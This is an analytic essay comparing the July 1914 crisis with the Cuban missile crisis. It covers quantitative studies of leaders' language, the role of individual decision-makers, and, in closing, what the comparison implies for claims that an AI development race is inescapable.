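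Hostility and violence both rose as war approached, and any two things that rise over the same five weeks will correlate. As a rough check, correlating the changes from each period to the next in the published averages, instead of the levels, lowers the figure to about −0.2. Correlating each change in hostility with the change in violence a period later gives a figure close to zero. With so few observations, these checks could miss a real effect. But the 0.64 shows only that leaders' language grew more hostile while their armies grew more active, not that one drove the other.

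The Stanford group also studied what happened between one side's move and the other's reply. For each coalition, they compared the enemy's actions, the hostility the coalition's leaders perceived, the hostility those leaders expressed, and the coalition's own actions.

| Correlation between | Germany and Austria-Hungary | Britain, France and Russia |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy's actions and own actions | 0.46 | 0.68 |
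| Enemy's actions and perceived hostility | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Perceived hostility and own actions | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Expressed hostility and own actions | 0.67 | 0.48 |

The Entente's actions followed those of its enemies fairly closely, while Germany and Austria-Hungary acted more in line with the hostility they themselves expressed. Holsti and colleagues concluded that there were two crises: a local war that Austria-Hungary had planned with little regard to what the other great powers did, and an unplanned slide into general war. This agrees with the diplomatic record, but each column is based on twelve observations, and a gap like that between 0.46 and 0.68 could easily arise by chance.

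They also found that German and Austro-Hungarian leaders overrated the hostility of the Entente's actions, while Entente leaders underrated the hostility of actions against them. The finding about the Entente is doubtful. Its score for perceived hostility is zero in five of the twelve periods, and because the scale starts at 1, a zero presumably means that the coders found no statements to score. In the other seven periods, Entente leaders on average also slightly overrated the hostility of their enemies' actions.

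### Time and alternatives

In *The 1914 Case*, Holsti (1965) used the same documents to study how stress affects decisions. He expected leaders to pay more attention to time as the crisis grew worse, to think less about the distant future, and to see different alternatives for themselves than for their enemies. He tested this by comparing the weeks up to 28 July with the last seven days of the crisis. He returned to the paper's themes in a 1972 book.

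In that final week, leaders increasingly believed that their potential enemies could and would deliver a sudden crippling blow, although no army in 1914 could do so. Van Evera reached a similar conclusion from individual quotations. Leaders also tended to think that they had only one option while the other side was free to choose. When Wilhelm learned of the Russian preparations, he wrote "Then I must mobilize too!", yet he told Nicholas that "it still lies in your power" to avert disaster.

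A ruler may say he has no choice as a tactic, because appearing to have none leaves the last chance of avoiding war to his opponent. But Holsti points out that the most private documents, including the Kaiser's marginal notes on telegrams, show much the same pattern as the rest. He also studied whether the volume of messages overwhelmed the governments, though he had no settled definition of how many were too many.

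One of his examples shows how a careless step could look like a threat. On 25 July the tsar approved his ministers' plans for a partial mobilisation that included the Black Sea fleet, and added "and Baltic" in his own hand. None of the ministers pointed out that mobilising the Baltic fleet was a hostile act towards Germany. The fleet was no match for the German navy, but Wilhelm took it seriously enough to order his own ships home from Norway, against his chancellor's advice.

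The Stanford group applied the same model to the missile crisis. In *Measuring Affect and Action in Inter National Reaction Models*, Holsti, Brody and North (1964) found that both sides perceived each other's actions rather accurately and responded at an appropriate level. When one side tried to slow or reverse the escalation, the other generally recognised this and answered in kind.

Perceptions were more accurate in 1962, with exceptions such as the American belief that Moscow had ordered the shootdown of the U-2 over Cuba. But the moves that year may have been easier to read. A ship either turned back or sailed on, and the blockade gave each side time to see which. Russia's partial mobilisation in 1914 was ambiguous even to calm observers. So the greater accuracy need not mean that the leaders in 1962 were better judges.

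### How complex the messages were

Another group of studies examines how leaders reason, whatever position they take. Integrative complexity is a score for how far a text recognises several points of view and relates them to one another. Suedfeld, Guttieri and Tetlock (2003), in *Assessing integrative complexity at a distance*, explain the scoring, which runs from 1 to 7. A paragraph scores 1 if it admits only one view, 3 if it accepts two views as legitimate without connecting them, 5 if it accepts both and weighs one against the other, and 7 if a general principle organises the connections. Their example of a 1 seems to come from the ExComm discussions. The speaker wants to tell the other side that the Americans will keep flying over, and "one shot and in we come".

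Scorers usually pick at least five paragraphs at random for each person and period, then average the paragraphs' scores. They can work alone only after their scores correlate at 0.85 or better with an expert's.

In *Integrative Complexity of Communications in International Crises*, Suedfeld and Tetlock (1977) scored diplomatic messages from five crises. Two led to war, in 1914 and in Korea in 1950, and three ended peacefully: Agadir in 1911, the Berlin blockade of 1948 and the missile crisis. Integrative complexity was significantly lower in the crises that led to war. As the climax approached, complexity fell in 1914 and rose in 1962.

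The Agadir crisis makes this more convincing than comparing only 1914 and 1962 would, because Europe in 1911 was much like Europe in 1914 and complexity still did not fall. However, five crises are a very small sample.

The private record of 1962 is also less reassuring than the diplomatic messages. Guttieri, Wallace and Suedfeld (1995), in *The Integrative Complexity of American Decision Makers in The Cuban Missile Crisis*, tracked the complexity of thinking in Kennedy's inner circle through the crisis. It rose at first, as the advisers grasped how serious the problem was and weighed their options, then fell as options closed and no settlement appeared. The hawks, who wanted early military action, scored no lower than the doves, who preferred diplomacy. This counts against the view that simple thinking leads to calls for force.

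The Kennedy brothers did not show the late decline in complexity. Suedfeld and colleagues connect this with the brothers' knowledge of the secret missile trade, which meant they could still see a way out. They write that only the brothers knew of the trade, but a few other advisers did too. If the explanation is right, a leader's complexity depended partly on whether he could see a solution, as well as on how much stress he was under.

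### Power and friendship

The psychologist David Winter counts power imagery, which covers passages about control, influence or prestige, and affiliation imagery, which covers passages about friendly relations. His *Asymmetrical Perceptions of Power in Crises* (2003) compared how newspapers and officials reported what each side had said. In 1914, British and German writers exaggerated the power imagery when they paraphrased the other side and toned it down when they paraphrased their own. Each country therefore looked more threatening to the other than its words justified. American and Soviet newspapers showed no such pattern during the missile crisis.

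The evidence for 1962 is thinner because it comes only from newspapers, while the evidence for 1914 also includes diplomatic documents. Soviet newspapers printed what their government wanted printed, so their restraint may reflect policy.

Winter also scored messages that governments sent each other. Each figure below is the power score minus the affiliation score, with both adjusted for their usual levels, so a higher number means a more domineering tone.

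| Messages | Early in the crisis | Late in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Britain and Germany, July 1914 | −8.33 | 3.33 |
| United States and Soviet Union, October 1962 | 10.67 | −10.50 |

The tone of the messages hardened in 1914 and softened in 1962, but the early messages of 1962 were much more domineering than the late messages of 1914. Someone who judged by the tone at the start would therefore have expected war in 1962 rather than in 1914. The figures for 1914 also leave out Austria-Hungary, Serbia and Russia, whose quarrel started the war.

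For a broader test, Winter matched nine crises that led to fighting with nine similar ones that did not. He paired 1914 with the European crises of 1909 to 1912, and the missile crisis with the Bay of Pigs, rather than pairing 1914 with 1962.

| Crisis that led to fighting | Peaceful crisis | Difference in power minus affiliation | Probability of so large a difference by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
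| Mexican War | Oregon boundary dispute | 0.92 | 0.025 |
| American Civil War | Compromise of 1850 | 0.05 | Not significant |
| First World War | Europe, 1909–1912 | 0.97 | 0.018 |
| Poland, 1939 | Munich, 1938 | 0.46 | 0.016 |
| United States and Japan, 1941 | United States and Japan, 1939 | −1.16 | 0.067 |
| United States in Vietnam | Indochina | 0.48 | 0.11 |
| Soviet Union and Hungary | Soviet Union and Poland | 2.21 | Below 0.001 |
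| Bay of Pigs | Cuban Missile Crisis | 0.62 | Not significant |
| Iraq and Kuwait, 1990 | Iraq and Kuwait, 1961 | 0.05 | Not significant |

Eight of the nine pairs differed in the expected direction. If either direction had been equally likely for each pair, the chance of at least eight would be about 2 per cent. Across all the documents, the difference was highly significant. In the same test, integrative complexity was higher in the peaceful crises, but a difference that large would arise by chance about 7.5 per cent of the time.

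The Pacific pair is the exception, because American and Japanese messages were friendlier in 1941, before Pearl Harbor, than in 1939, when the two countries did not go to war. One likely reason is that Japanese diplomats kept negotiating while their navy prepared a surprise attack, so their government had good reason to sound friendly.

Kennedy and Khrushchev were in office during both the Bay of Pigs invasion and the missile crisis, so a change of leaders cannot explain any difference in outcome. But the sample is too small to show much. *The Motivational Basis of Concessions and Compromise* uses twelve documents for the missile crisis and seven for the Bay of Pigs. Because so few official texts survived from the invasion, Langner and Winter had to include some from the days after the fighting had ended.

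### Cause or symptom

Softer language may help end a crisis, but leaders also soften their language when a crisis is already ending. Langner and Winter write that differences within their pairs could be either a cause or an effect of the outcome. The sequence of events in 1962 suggests that at least some of the change was an effect. Khrushchev was thinking of withdrawing the missiles before he sent his first conciliatory letter. In 1914, the ministers in Vienna had chosen war with Serbia three weeks before the most hostile messages.

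Holsti himself cites the sociologist Theodore Abel, who concluded in 1941 that governments decide on war after careful calculation, long before the fighting starts, and never because of emotional tension. Studies of surprise attacks support this conclusion. According to Suedfeld and colleagues, integrative complexity falls before the attack in the country planning it but not in the victim. The attacker has already decided on war by then, while the victim does not know an attack is coming. But planning a war is also stressful, so this finding does not rule out stress as a cause of the fall.

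Experiments provide some evidence that the tone of a message can affect the reply. Langner and Winter had people answer a diplomatic letter in a simulation of the missile crisis. The letter's imagery and concessions affected what they wrote back. This shows that a conciliatory message can bring out a conciliatory reply, at least from people who are not responsible for a country.

Researchers have also checked whether perceptions change before events do. McCormick (1975), in *Decisions, Events and Perceptions in International Crises*, built on the Stanford work and coded Israeli statements before the wars of 1967 and 1973. Perceived threat rose sharply several days before both wars, and it predicted the fighting much better than the two sides' earlier actions did. His measure of time pressure was too insensitive to be useful. Both of his cases ended in war, and he had not yet examined quiet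 periods for false alarms, so his results don't show how often perceived threat rises and then falls without a war, as it must have done in 1962.

Another objection is that leaders choose their words for an audience. They may sound simple to look firm, or thoughtful to look reasonable. If so, simplification should appear in public statements and not in private ones. Guttieri and colleagues found that the private statements of Kennedy's circle were more complex than the public ones. Suedfeld and colleagues count one other study that found such a difference and three that did not. They add that leaders may write even private notes with posterity in mind, which makes the objection almost impossible to refute.

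Coders may also read the outcome into the text, since a coder who recognizes the names Sazonov and Berchtold knows that the crisis ended in war. The coder who scored Winter's documents knew neither the hypotheses nor the details of the crises. Suedfeld and colleagues found no significant difference between the scores of coders who knew the background and those who did not, or between scores for original texts and official translations. The small number of crises is a more serious weakness than the coding.

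### Scoring by computer

Computer scoring has made it possible to study far more cases. Morrison (2023), in *The integrative complexity of the heads of government*, scored 1.3 million paragraphs by 95 American, British and Soviet or Russian leaders with a program that approximates human scoring. He matched them to the crises in the International Crisis Behavior data from 1918 to 2019 and had enough text for 142 of them.

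Morrison set out two opposite predictions. Leaders who think in complex ways may be better at finding a settlement, which would prevent violence. But leaders who think simply may look more resolute, so opponents challenge them less. The results gave some support to the first prediction. Complexity tended to be low in the months before a crisis began, and leaders with lower complexity scores during a crisis responded more forcefully. The link between low scores and forceful responses was no longer significant once Morrison controlled for how the crisis had started and how much was at stake. A violent opening may therefore explain both the simpler language and the harsher response.

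His 2024 dissertation, *The relationship between political leaders' integrative complexity and the use of violence*, extended the work back to the nineteenth century. Lower complexity was associated with more reliance on violence, more hostility and more deaths, even with several other variables controlled. But it did not significantly predict who would start the violence, which is the question an explanation of July 1914 most needs to answer.

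Computer scoring may also miss what human scorers notice. *The Complexity Construct in Political Psychology* (Suedfeld, 2010) compared human scoring with a different program and found a low correlation, which fell to zero for the more complex texts. Human scores of the Georgian president's statements followed the rise and fall of tension around the 2008 war with Russia, while the program's scores did not.

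Morrison found that leaders used more complex language when a crisis threatened to destroy or gravely damage their country, which is hard to reconcile with the simple idea that danger makes people think crudely. The rise in complexity in 1962 may therefore have come partly from the fear of nuclear war, which would make it a result of the situation rather than of the leaders' temperament. Fear of ruin did not have that effect in 1914, when Austria-Hungary's leaders thought their empire's survival was at stake. Morrison cannot explain this contrast because his data include neither Austria-Hungary nor Germany.

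Individuals also respond differently to the same crisis. In the Berlin crisis of 1958, American complexity was among the lowest in Morrison's data and Soviet complexity among the highest. Suedfeld and colleagues report that a few statesmen who held high office for long periods, including Gromyko, kept their complexity fairly high in crises while their colleagues' fell.

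## Leaders: would other people have chosen differently?

The studies of documents found that people in the same crisis did not all react in the same way. If they also wanted different things done, it may have mattered who was in charge. We can't test how another Kaiser would have acted in July 1914, but the arguments within governments before they act provide some evidence. If people with the same information and similar duties recommend opposite courses, the situation alone does not determine their choice. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the situation may have left them little choice or nobody may have dared to object.

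| Decision | Competing views | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Vienna, 7 July 1914: whether to provoke a war with Serbia | Tisza wanted to try diplomacy first | Tisza gave way a week later |
| Berlin, 28 July 1914: how to treat the Serbian reply | Wilhelm wanted Austria-Hungary to stop in Belgrade; Bethmann Hollweg did not want to seem to restrain it | Vienna received a weak version of the proposal after declaring war |
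| St Petersburg, 29–30 July 1914: whether to mobilise against Germany | Sazonov and the generals pressed for it; Nicholas hesitated | Nicholas gave the order, cancelled it and gave it again |
| Moscow, May 1962: whether to send nuclear missiles to Cuba | Anastas Mikoyan, Khrushchev's deputy, objected | Khrushchev sent them |
| Washington, 16–20 October 1962: air strike or blockade | The Joint Chiefs and several advisers wanted to strike | Kennedy chose the blockade |
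| Moscow, 25–28 October 1962: whether to withdraw the missiles | No recorded disagreement | Khrushchev withdrew them |
| Washington, 27 October 1962: how to answer the shootdown | Kennedy had earlier promised an attack on the battery | He held back |

### Two missing voices in Vienna

As prime minister of Hungary, Tisza governed half the empire and had a say in any decision for war. In *Confrontation with Serbia*, Williamson (1993) describes how Tisza argued for confronting Serbia diplomatically first and using force only if that failed. He threatened to use Hungary's special status to block the war, and on 8 July he sent Franz Joseph a memorandum urging caution. Neither the emperor nor Berchtold changed course.

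Tisza agreed to war on 14 July. He seems to have been impressed by the warning that Romania, with Serbian backing, might threaten the Hungarian province of Transylvania. He also obtained a promise that the empire would annex no more Balkan land, and so take in no more Slavs. After that he became one of the most ardent supporters of revenge.

Tisza's resistance may not even have delayed the war. On 6 July Conrad learned that many soldiers based in Zagreb, Cracow, Budapest and other cities were away on harvest leave, under a policy he had introduced. Recalling them would have disrupted the railways and alerted the rest of Europe, so he let the leave run until 25 July. Williamson suspects that Berchtold did not hurry to persuade Tisza because the army could not move anyway.

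Archduke Franz Ferdinand would have been harder to ignore, but his case is an awkward counterfactual because if he had lived, there would have been no murder to avenge. A fairer test is to imagine that the assassins had killed only the governor of Bosnia, Oskar Potiorek. The archduke had opposed war with Serbia in his last years and might well have done so again, though his biographer Alma Hannig, cited in 1914-1918-online, thinks it would be wrong to count him as a member of a "peace party". His death was also at least partly related to his politics. Princip testified that the archduke, as a future ruler, would have introduced reforms that stood in the way of uniting the South Slavs.

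### Second thoughts in Berlin and St Petersburg

Wilhelm had promised Austria-Hungary his support on 5 July and complained when his ambassador in Vienna advised caution. The Serbian reply reached Berlin on the evening of 27 July, and Wilhelm read it the next morning. He called it a brilliant achievement and proposed the "Halt in Belgrade" plan. *The First World War* considers whether he had suddenly grasped the risk, had begun to fear Britain or only wanted to look peaceful, and concludes that nobody can say.

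Austria-Hungary declared war that same day. German officials had known since the previous afternoon that the declaration was coming, according to Mental Floss, and had not asked Vienna to wait. Bethmann Hollweg passed on the Belgrade idea only that evening. He told his ambassador to take care not to give the impression that Germany wished to hold Austria-Hungary back. He explained that the aim was to let Austria-Hungary cripple Serbian agitation without starting a world war or, if that war could not be avoided, to improve the conditions under which Germany would fight it.

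The two most senior men in the German government read the same Serbian note and wanted different things. This is probably the best evidence from 1914 that individuals mattered, but it also suggests that a ruler's change of mind could achieve little if he did not insist on it. Wilhelm did not insist, and when he learned on 30 July that Russia had been taking military measures for five days, he refused to mediate any further.

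The Kaiser's plan might have failed even if Bethmann Hollweg had sent it to Vienna promptly and in full. *The First World War* asks who would have guaranteed that the rest of Europe would stand by while Austrian troops held Belgrade. Berchtold's later answer to Berlin showed that he did not want a temporary occupation.

Nicholas had even more trouble making up his mind. He cancelled general mobilisation because of Wilhelm's telegram, and Sazonov then needed almost an hour to convince him that war had become inevitable and that he should renew the order. The historian Luigi Albertini thought that if Russia had waited longer, the powers would probably have agreed on something like the halt in Belgrade.

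An earlier crisis suggests that the tsar's choice depended partly on who was advising him. In November 1912 his prime minister, Vladimir Kokovtsov, talked him out of a more threatening mobilisation. A British diplomat reported in 1913 that Kokovtsov would be a strong influence for peace at any price as long as he stayed in office. Nicholas dismissed him in January 1914, and ministers who wanted a firmer policy gained influence. But the quarrel in 1912 was over a Serbian port on the Adriatic, and Kokovtsov might have found it harder to urge restraint when Serbia itself was under attack.

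### Kennedy against his advisers

An attack was the leading option in Washington from the start. The first meeting ended with the Pentagon preparing plans for a quick air strike, perhaps followed by an invasion, according to University of Virginia Press' *Meeting on the Cuban Missile Crisis on 16 October 1962*. The State Department was to work out how to act without surprising allies.

By the evening of 18 October Kennedy was leaning towards a blockade. General Taylor told the other chiefs this the next morning, as the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 19* record. Kennedy met the chiefs later that day to tell them his decision rather than ask for their advice, according to History News Network's *Capturing History as it Really Happened in October 1962 (Part 4)*. He argued that an attack on Cuba would give the Soviet Union "a clear line to take Berlin".

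But when one adviser said that they had reached a tentative consensus for a blockade, Taylor replied that he had not agreed and that the chiefs had reserved their position, according to Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis*. On 20 October he told the chiefs that the president might want to strike as early as the next morning, according to the State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 20*. Either Kennedy was less certain than he had sounded or Taylor was keeping a strike available as an option.

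Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, wanted to offer more than Kennedy's other advisers did. He suggested a summit meeting and either making Cuba neutral or giving up the American naval base at Guantánamo. Kennedy disagreed with him too, and rejected these ideas on 21 October, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume XI*. The blockade was a middle course between proposals from men Kennedy had appointed himself, so it is hard to call it the only option a competent president could have seen.

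The evidence from 27 October is stronger, because Kennedy departed from his own announced policy. After the U-2 was shot down over Cuba, a president who carried out the agreed response would have bombed a Soviet battery. Kennedy thought this would kill Soviet soldiers and escalate the crisis just as Khrushchev was offering a deal. Morgan also describes him returning repeatedly that day to the idea of trading the missiles in Turkey, although most of ExComm opposed it.

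### Khrushchev and the Presidium

The sharpest disagreement in Moscow came before the crisis. Sending the missiles was Khrushchev's own idea, and he did not ask his intelligence analysts how the Americans would react. Gromyko warned him of a political explosion in the United States. When Khrushchev put the plan to the Presidium in May, only Mikoyan openly opposed it. Several aides and Cuban officials later urged him to announce a defence treaty and a shipment of conventional weapons instead. Morgan thinks this would have protected Cuba better, because a secret nuclear deployment invited the attack it was supposed to prevent.

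On 25 October, Khrushchev proposed to the Presidium the bargain that he first offered Kennedy the next day. His retreat therefore began before the shootdown and Castro's letter. Two officials took separate notes of the meeting, and both sets confirm the proposal. They survive as the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol No. 61* (1962) and *Presidium Protocol 61* (1962). Early American accounts dated the retreat too late, making it look as if he gave way under pressure the night after his offer to Kennedy.

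Khrushchev did not expect an attack when he made the proposal. According to the fuller notes, he said that the United States would not attack Cuba and that the Americans were frightened. He thought he could withdraw the medium-range missiles and leave others, and he insisted that this was not capitulation. He added that the Soviet Union could strike the United States from its own territory, and that the future depended on the Soviet Union, not Cuba.

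Two days later he still doubted that the Americans would invade, but added that nobody could guarantee they wouldn't. He now asked for the removal of American bases in Turkey and Pakistan, which would let him claim a victory, as the CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 62* (1962) shows. He told his colleagues that they should not be obstinate and that they could assess later whether they had made a mistake.

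This fits the idea that even a small chance of nuclear war was enough to make Khrushchev settle, and fits less well with the idea that he retreated because he was convinced the Americans would fight.

On 28 October the Presidium agreed to dismantle the missiles. The CPSU Central Committee's *Presidium Protocol 63* (1962) records this decision and Khrushchev's dictation of his letter to Kennedy before it mentions Dobrynin's report of his meeting with Robert Kennedy. If the notes follow the order of events, Khrushchev had decided to dismantle the missiles before the Presidium discussed the private promise about Turkey. Khrushchev also reported that he had given an order to retaliate if the Americans attacked, so the danger lasted until the bargain was public.

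The Presidium endorsed each of Khrushchev's proposals that week, which is hard to interpret. Perhaps every Soviet leader would have looked for a way out by then, or perhaps his colleagues were used to approving what he wanted. They had approved the deployment five months earlier with only one open objection.

### How Grey and Kennedy used history

Leaders often decide what to do by asking what worked last time. In 1912 and 1913 Grey had chaired a conference of ambassadors in London that dealt with disputes from the Balkan Wars, and no general war had followed. On 9 July 1914 he told the German ambassador that he would continue the same policy. He planned to wait until the danger became acute and then call the ambassadors together again.

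Grey saw early that the murder might lead to a general war. But he did not bring the crisis to the cabinet until 24 July, and he spent that weekend in the country. He believed that a conference could start work within a day, although the powers had taken three weeks to agree to the previous one. His cabinet colleague the Marquess of Crewe later thought that the whole government had been "a little over-flattered" by the success of that earlier conference.

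The conference had probably done less to keep the peace than Grey believed. British diplomats reported at the time that the Balkan crises had ended peacefully because Russia was unwilling to risk war for its clients. Röhl thinks historians have overrated diplomacy in the winter of 1912. In his account, the British threat that held Germany back that December also kept Austria-Hungary from attacking Serbia. Either explanation should have worried Grey in 1914, because Russia had since become more determined and he had given Germany no comparable warning.

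The analogy also affected what Grey asked for. The earlier conference had helped contain wars already under way among small states, so he concentrated on keeping armies from crossing frontiers. He treated Russian mobilisation as almost inevitable and did not make stopping it a condition of the talks. Russia had already ordered general mobilisation by 31 July, when he first proposed that the four powers not directly involved promise Austria-Hungary full satisfaction, within the limits of Serbian sovereignty, while everyone suspended military preparations.

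Historians disagree about how much Grey's inactivity in the early weeks mattered. Schroeder considered it one of the most important developments of the crisis. Mombauer, in 1914-1918-online, thinks it unfair to treat Grey's hesitant policy as a cause of the war. If Vienna would have rejected any conference, proposing one sooner would have changed little.

The example of 1914 made Kennedy more cautious. He had recently read *The Guns of August* (1962), Barbara Tuchman's history of the opening of the First World War, and took it as a warning about leaders who blunder into catastrophe. The Los Angeles Times' *100 years after World War I, what have we learned?* reports that he often mentioned the book to his advisers and had copies sent to American military bases. He told his brother that he would not follow a course that allowed anyone to write a comparable book called *The Missiles of October*.

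Allison (2014), in *Just How Likely Is Another World War?*, goes further and argues that Kennedy several times went against his inclinations to avoid the mistakes of 1914. This is plausible but hard to prove. Kennedy had other reasons to be careful, including the Bay of Pigs, which had damaged his trust in the CIA and, to a lesser extent, in his military advisers. The remark about *The Missiles of October* also comes from Robert Kennedy, whose memoir left out much that was inconvenient.

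Later historians, with access to more archives, have given German planning a larger part in the outbreak of war, and simple blundering a smaller one, than the account Kennedy relied on. Many historians now reject that account, but Kennedy still drew a useful conclusion from it, whereas Grey drew a dangerous one from crises he had managed himself. An analogy based on poor history can still help a leader if it makes him look for ways in which his plans might go wrong.

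### One crisis changed the other

Some of Kennedy's care in October 1962 came from reading about what had happened in 1914, which Grey and Bethmann Hollweg could not have known in July of that year. This is a problem for critics of structural explanations who want to use the 1962 crisis to show what more careful leaders could have done in 1914.

Suppose, for illustration, that a crisis has a 60 per cent chance of ending in war when leaders have no precedent like 1914 to learn from, and a 30 per cent chance when they do. The probability of war in the first crisis and peace in the second is then 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. If leaders learned nothing and the chance of war stayed at 60 per cent, the probability would be 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The record therefore fits better with the assumption that leaders learned, but if they did, the peace of 1962 is weak evidence about whether the leaders of 1914 could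 have managed their own crisis.

By 1962, two world wars had made general war look much less like an ordinary instrument of policy, and the second had ended with the use of nuclear weapons. Anyone of Kennedy's generation would have known this, so part of what looks like his personal caution came from common knowledge. A structural theorist can reasonably count that knowledge as part of the situation.

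### Would the situation have disciplined anyone?

A structural theorist can accept the record of disagreement and still argue that leaders differ less when they can all see how destructive a war is likely to be. In 1914 ministers in Vienna argued about whether to start a war. In 1962 Kennedy's advisers disagreed only about conventional steps, and the Presidium notes contain no proposal for a pre-emptive strike. This limits how much differences between leaders can explain, but only slightly, because an air strike or invasion might have led to a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

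Political systems also influence who leads and what leaders can risk doing. Glaeser emphasises that an American president directs foreign policy while also seeking re-election, and that both parties competed to be tougher on communism. He concludes that Kennedy would more likely than not have ordered an invasion if Khrushchev had not backed down. On 27 October Kennedy was interested in a trade, which is evidence against this conclusion. But he could make the concession only by hiding it from voters, which supports Glaeser's view of the political pressure on him.

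In Russia, the tsar dismissed Kokovtsov, the minister most likely to restrain him. In Germany, Moltke kept his post after years of recommending war. In Austria-Hungary, Franz Joseph dismissed Conrad in 1911, after Conrad had pressed for war with Italy, but reappointed him a year later. Rulers made these choices, but the choices were also typical of governments that valued firmness, so replacing one man at random might have brought in someone with similar views. It is more useful to ask who could realistically have held each office. Kokovtsov could have remained in his, and Richard Nixon, who narrowly lost the 1960 election, could have been president in 1962, though nobody knows what he would have done.

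Leaders are unreliable witnesses on this point. In February 1918 Bethmann Hollweg accepted that Germany bore a large part of the blame, but he said that the hostile coalition, imperial rivalry and Vienna's decline had "forced us to adopt a policy of utmost risk" (Jarausch 1969, *The Illusion of Limited War*). He had an incentive to blame circumstances because his gamble had failed, while Kennedy's circle had an incentive after 1962 to credit good judgement.

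Both leaders of 1962 had also helped create the crisis they settled. Khrushchev had sent the missiles in secret. Kennedy had approved the Bay of Pigs invasion and a covert campaign against Castro, and he had let work on the missile sites in Turkey go ahead. *Mikoyan talks* includes a Cuban leader's verdict, apparently Castro's, that Khrushchev "caused that crisis by his stubbornness, and then resolved it". Their part in causing the crisis counts against praising the two men as models of statesmanship, but it supports the leadership explanation, because Mikoyan might not have sent the missiles if he had been in charge in Moscow.

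### Skill, luck and the legend of 1962

A decision deserves credit if it made sense given what the leader knew and would have lowered the danger in most of the ways events could have gone. The blockade passes that test fairly well, because it left time for talks and Kennedy could still have ordered an attack later. His restraint after the shootdown also passes fairly well, because he held back even though he wrongly assumed that Moscow had ordered it.

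Other parts of the outcome owed more to chance. Kennedy did not know that Soviet forces in Cuba had nuclear weapons for use against an invasion, so by putting off an attack he avoided a danger he had not considered. Khrushchev made his demand about Turkey soon after reading a translated newspaper column in which Walter Lippmann suggested a missile swap. Morgan says it is possible, though unproven, that an American official had prompted Lippmann. Neither leader could count on the officers and crews involved to show as much restraint as he did.

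Early accounts left little room for chance. Theodore Sorensen and Arthur Schlesinger, who had both worked for Kennedy, wrote books soon after his death, and Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, which Sorensen heavily edited, appeared in 1969. These books portrayed a president who calmly weighed his options and made the Soviet Union back down. In a comment on the CPSU Central Committee's record of 28 October, the translator of the Presidium notes calls *Thirteen Days* fanciful and points out that it glossed over the missile trade.

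Kennedy's secret recordings, released in stages until 2004, changed how ExComm's deliberations are understood. The sociologist David Gibson studied how its members talked to one another. According to Morgan's summary of his findings, nobody could show that a blockade alone would make Khrushchev remove the missiles. The group reached agreement partly by no longer discussing some risks, such as having to bomb working missiles if the blockade failed. As members realised which way Kennedy was leaning, they adjusted their debate to him. The process was less orderly than the legend suggests, and the president's judgement mattered more than the quality of the group's analysis.

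The legend lasted partly because the public did not know what Kennedy had given up. *Essence of Victory* uses the missile crisis to argue that people's judgments of who won a confrontation depend less on the terms of the settlement than on their existing biases, how they come to describe the experience, and how governments manage opinion. For years Americans could therefore see October 1962 as a triumph of firmness, much as Grey had seen the London conference as a triumph of diplomacy.

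## What the two crises imply for the claim that an AI race is inescapable

Many people who build or regulate artificial intelligence (AI) say they cannot slow down because a rival would overtake them. Their argument resembles structural explanations of 1914. Its general form is the inescapability claim, that competitive pressure leaves AI developers and states no real option but to race. If the claim is true, replacing the people in charge would change little.

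### What the claim assumes

The argument needs three premises:

1. Whoever first builds sufficiently powerful AI gains a decisive and lasting advantage.
2. Competitors cannot verify that a rival is holding back.
3. If one competitor holds back, the others continue at the same speed, so its restraint changes only who wins.

*The AI Race Isn’t Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) collects statements by American politicians who take much of this for granted. The White House's AI Action Plan of 2025 begins by placing the country "in a race to achieve global dominance". Vice President JD Vance worried that if Americans paused for safety, they could end up "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I." Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, argued that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means the match between what an AI system pursues and what people want.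 The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, wrote that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds a more careful version of this claim. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that not building AI either deprives people of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". This applies the third premise to a complete stop. But he also argues in the essay that companies must slow how fast they improve their models, so he evidently thinks there is a choice about speed.

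The first premise combines several claims that people can accept or reject separately. In an essay for the research organisation Convergence Analysis, Mateusz distinguishes four:

- AI could in principle give a superpower enough superiority to dominate the world.
- It would be good if the United States were the country to get it.
- The United States could get it soon enough to justify the effort.
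- Racing would still be its best option after other countries had reacted.

Mateusz finds that advocates usually argue only for the last of these, and often assert instead that China would race anyway. The third is doubtful even if AI becomes very powerful. The United States was far stronger than its opponents in Vietnam, Afghanistan and Iraq and still failed to impose its will on them.

### Railways and avalanches

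Before the current AI race began, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) used the railways of 1914 to introduce the idea of structural risk from AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI*. At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Zwetsloot and Dafoe pointed out that, on a prominent interpretation of 1914, railways helped cause the war although nobody misused them and they worked as intended. On this view, their interlocking schedules forced governments to decide quickly and to mobilise completely or not at all. They acknowledged that scholars still dispute this, and the evidence about the Russian and German timetables is mixed.

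The example is meant to separate two counterfactuals, so it does not depend on that dispute. Someone who blames misuse or accident asks how the harm would have changed if one person had acted differently. A structural analyst assumes that in many situations the danger would have stayed about the same. Zwetsloot and Dafoe compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope was so steep than what set the snow moving.

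They also give an example from AI, the 2018 crash in which one of Uber's self-driving cars killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the software had detected the victim in time, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake. The engineers feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than its competitors, and wanted to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of closing their unit.

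The Uber crash was an accident, but the engineers' incentives also helped cause it. A more stubborn engineer might have left the emergency braking on, so the case is not purely structural. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI* therefore treats structure as a way of looking at any risk, not as a separate category. On this view, it makes no sense to ask what share of the danger from AI is structural, but one can ask how much a particular danger would shrink if the incentives changed.

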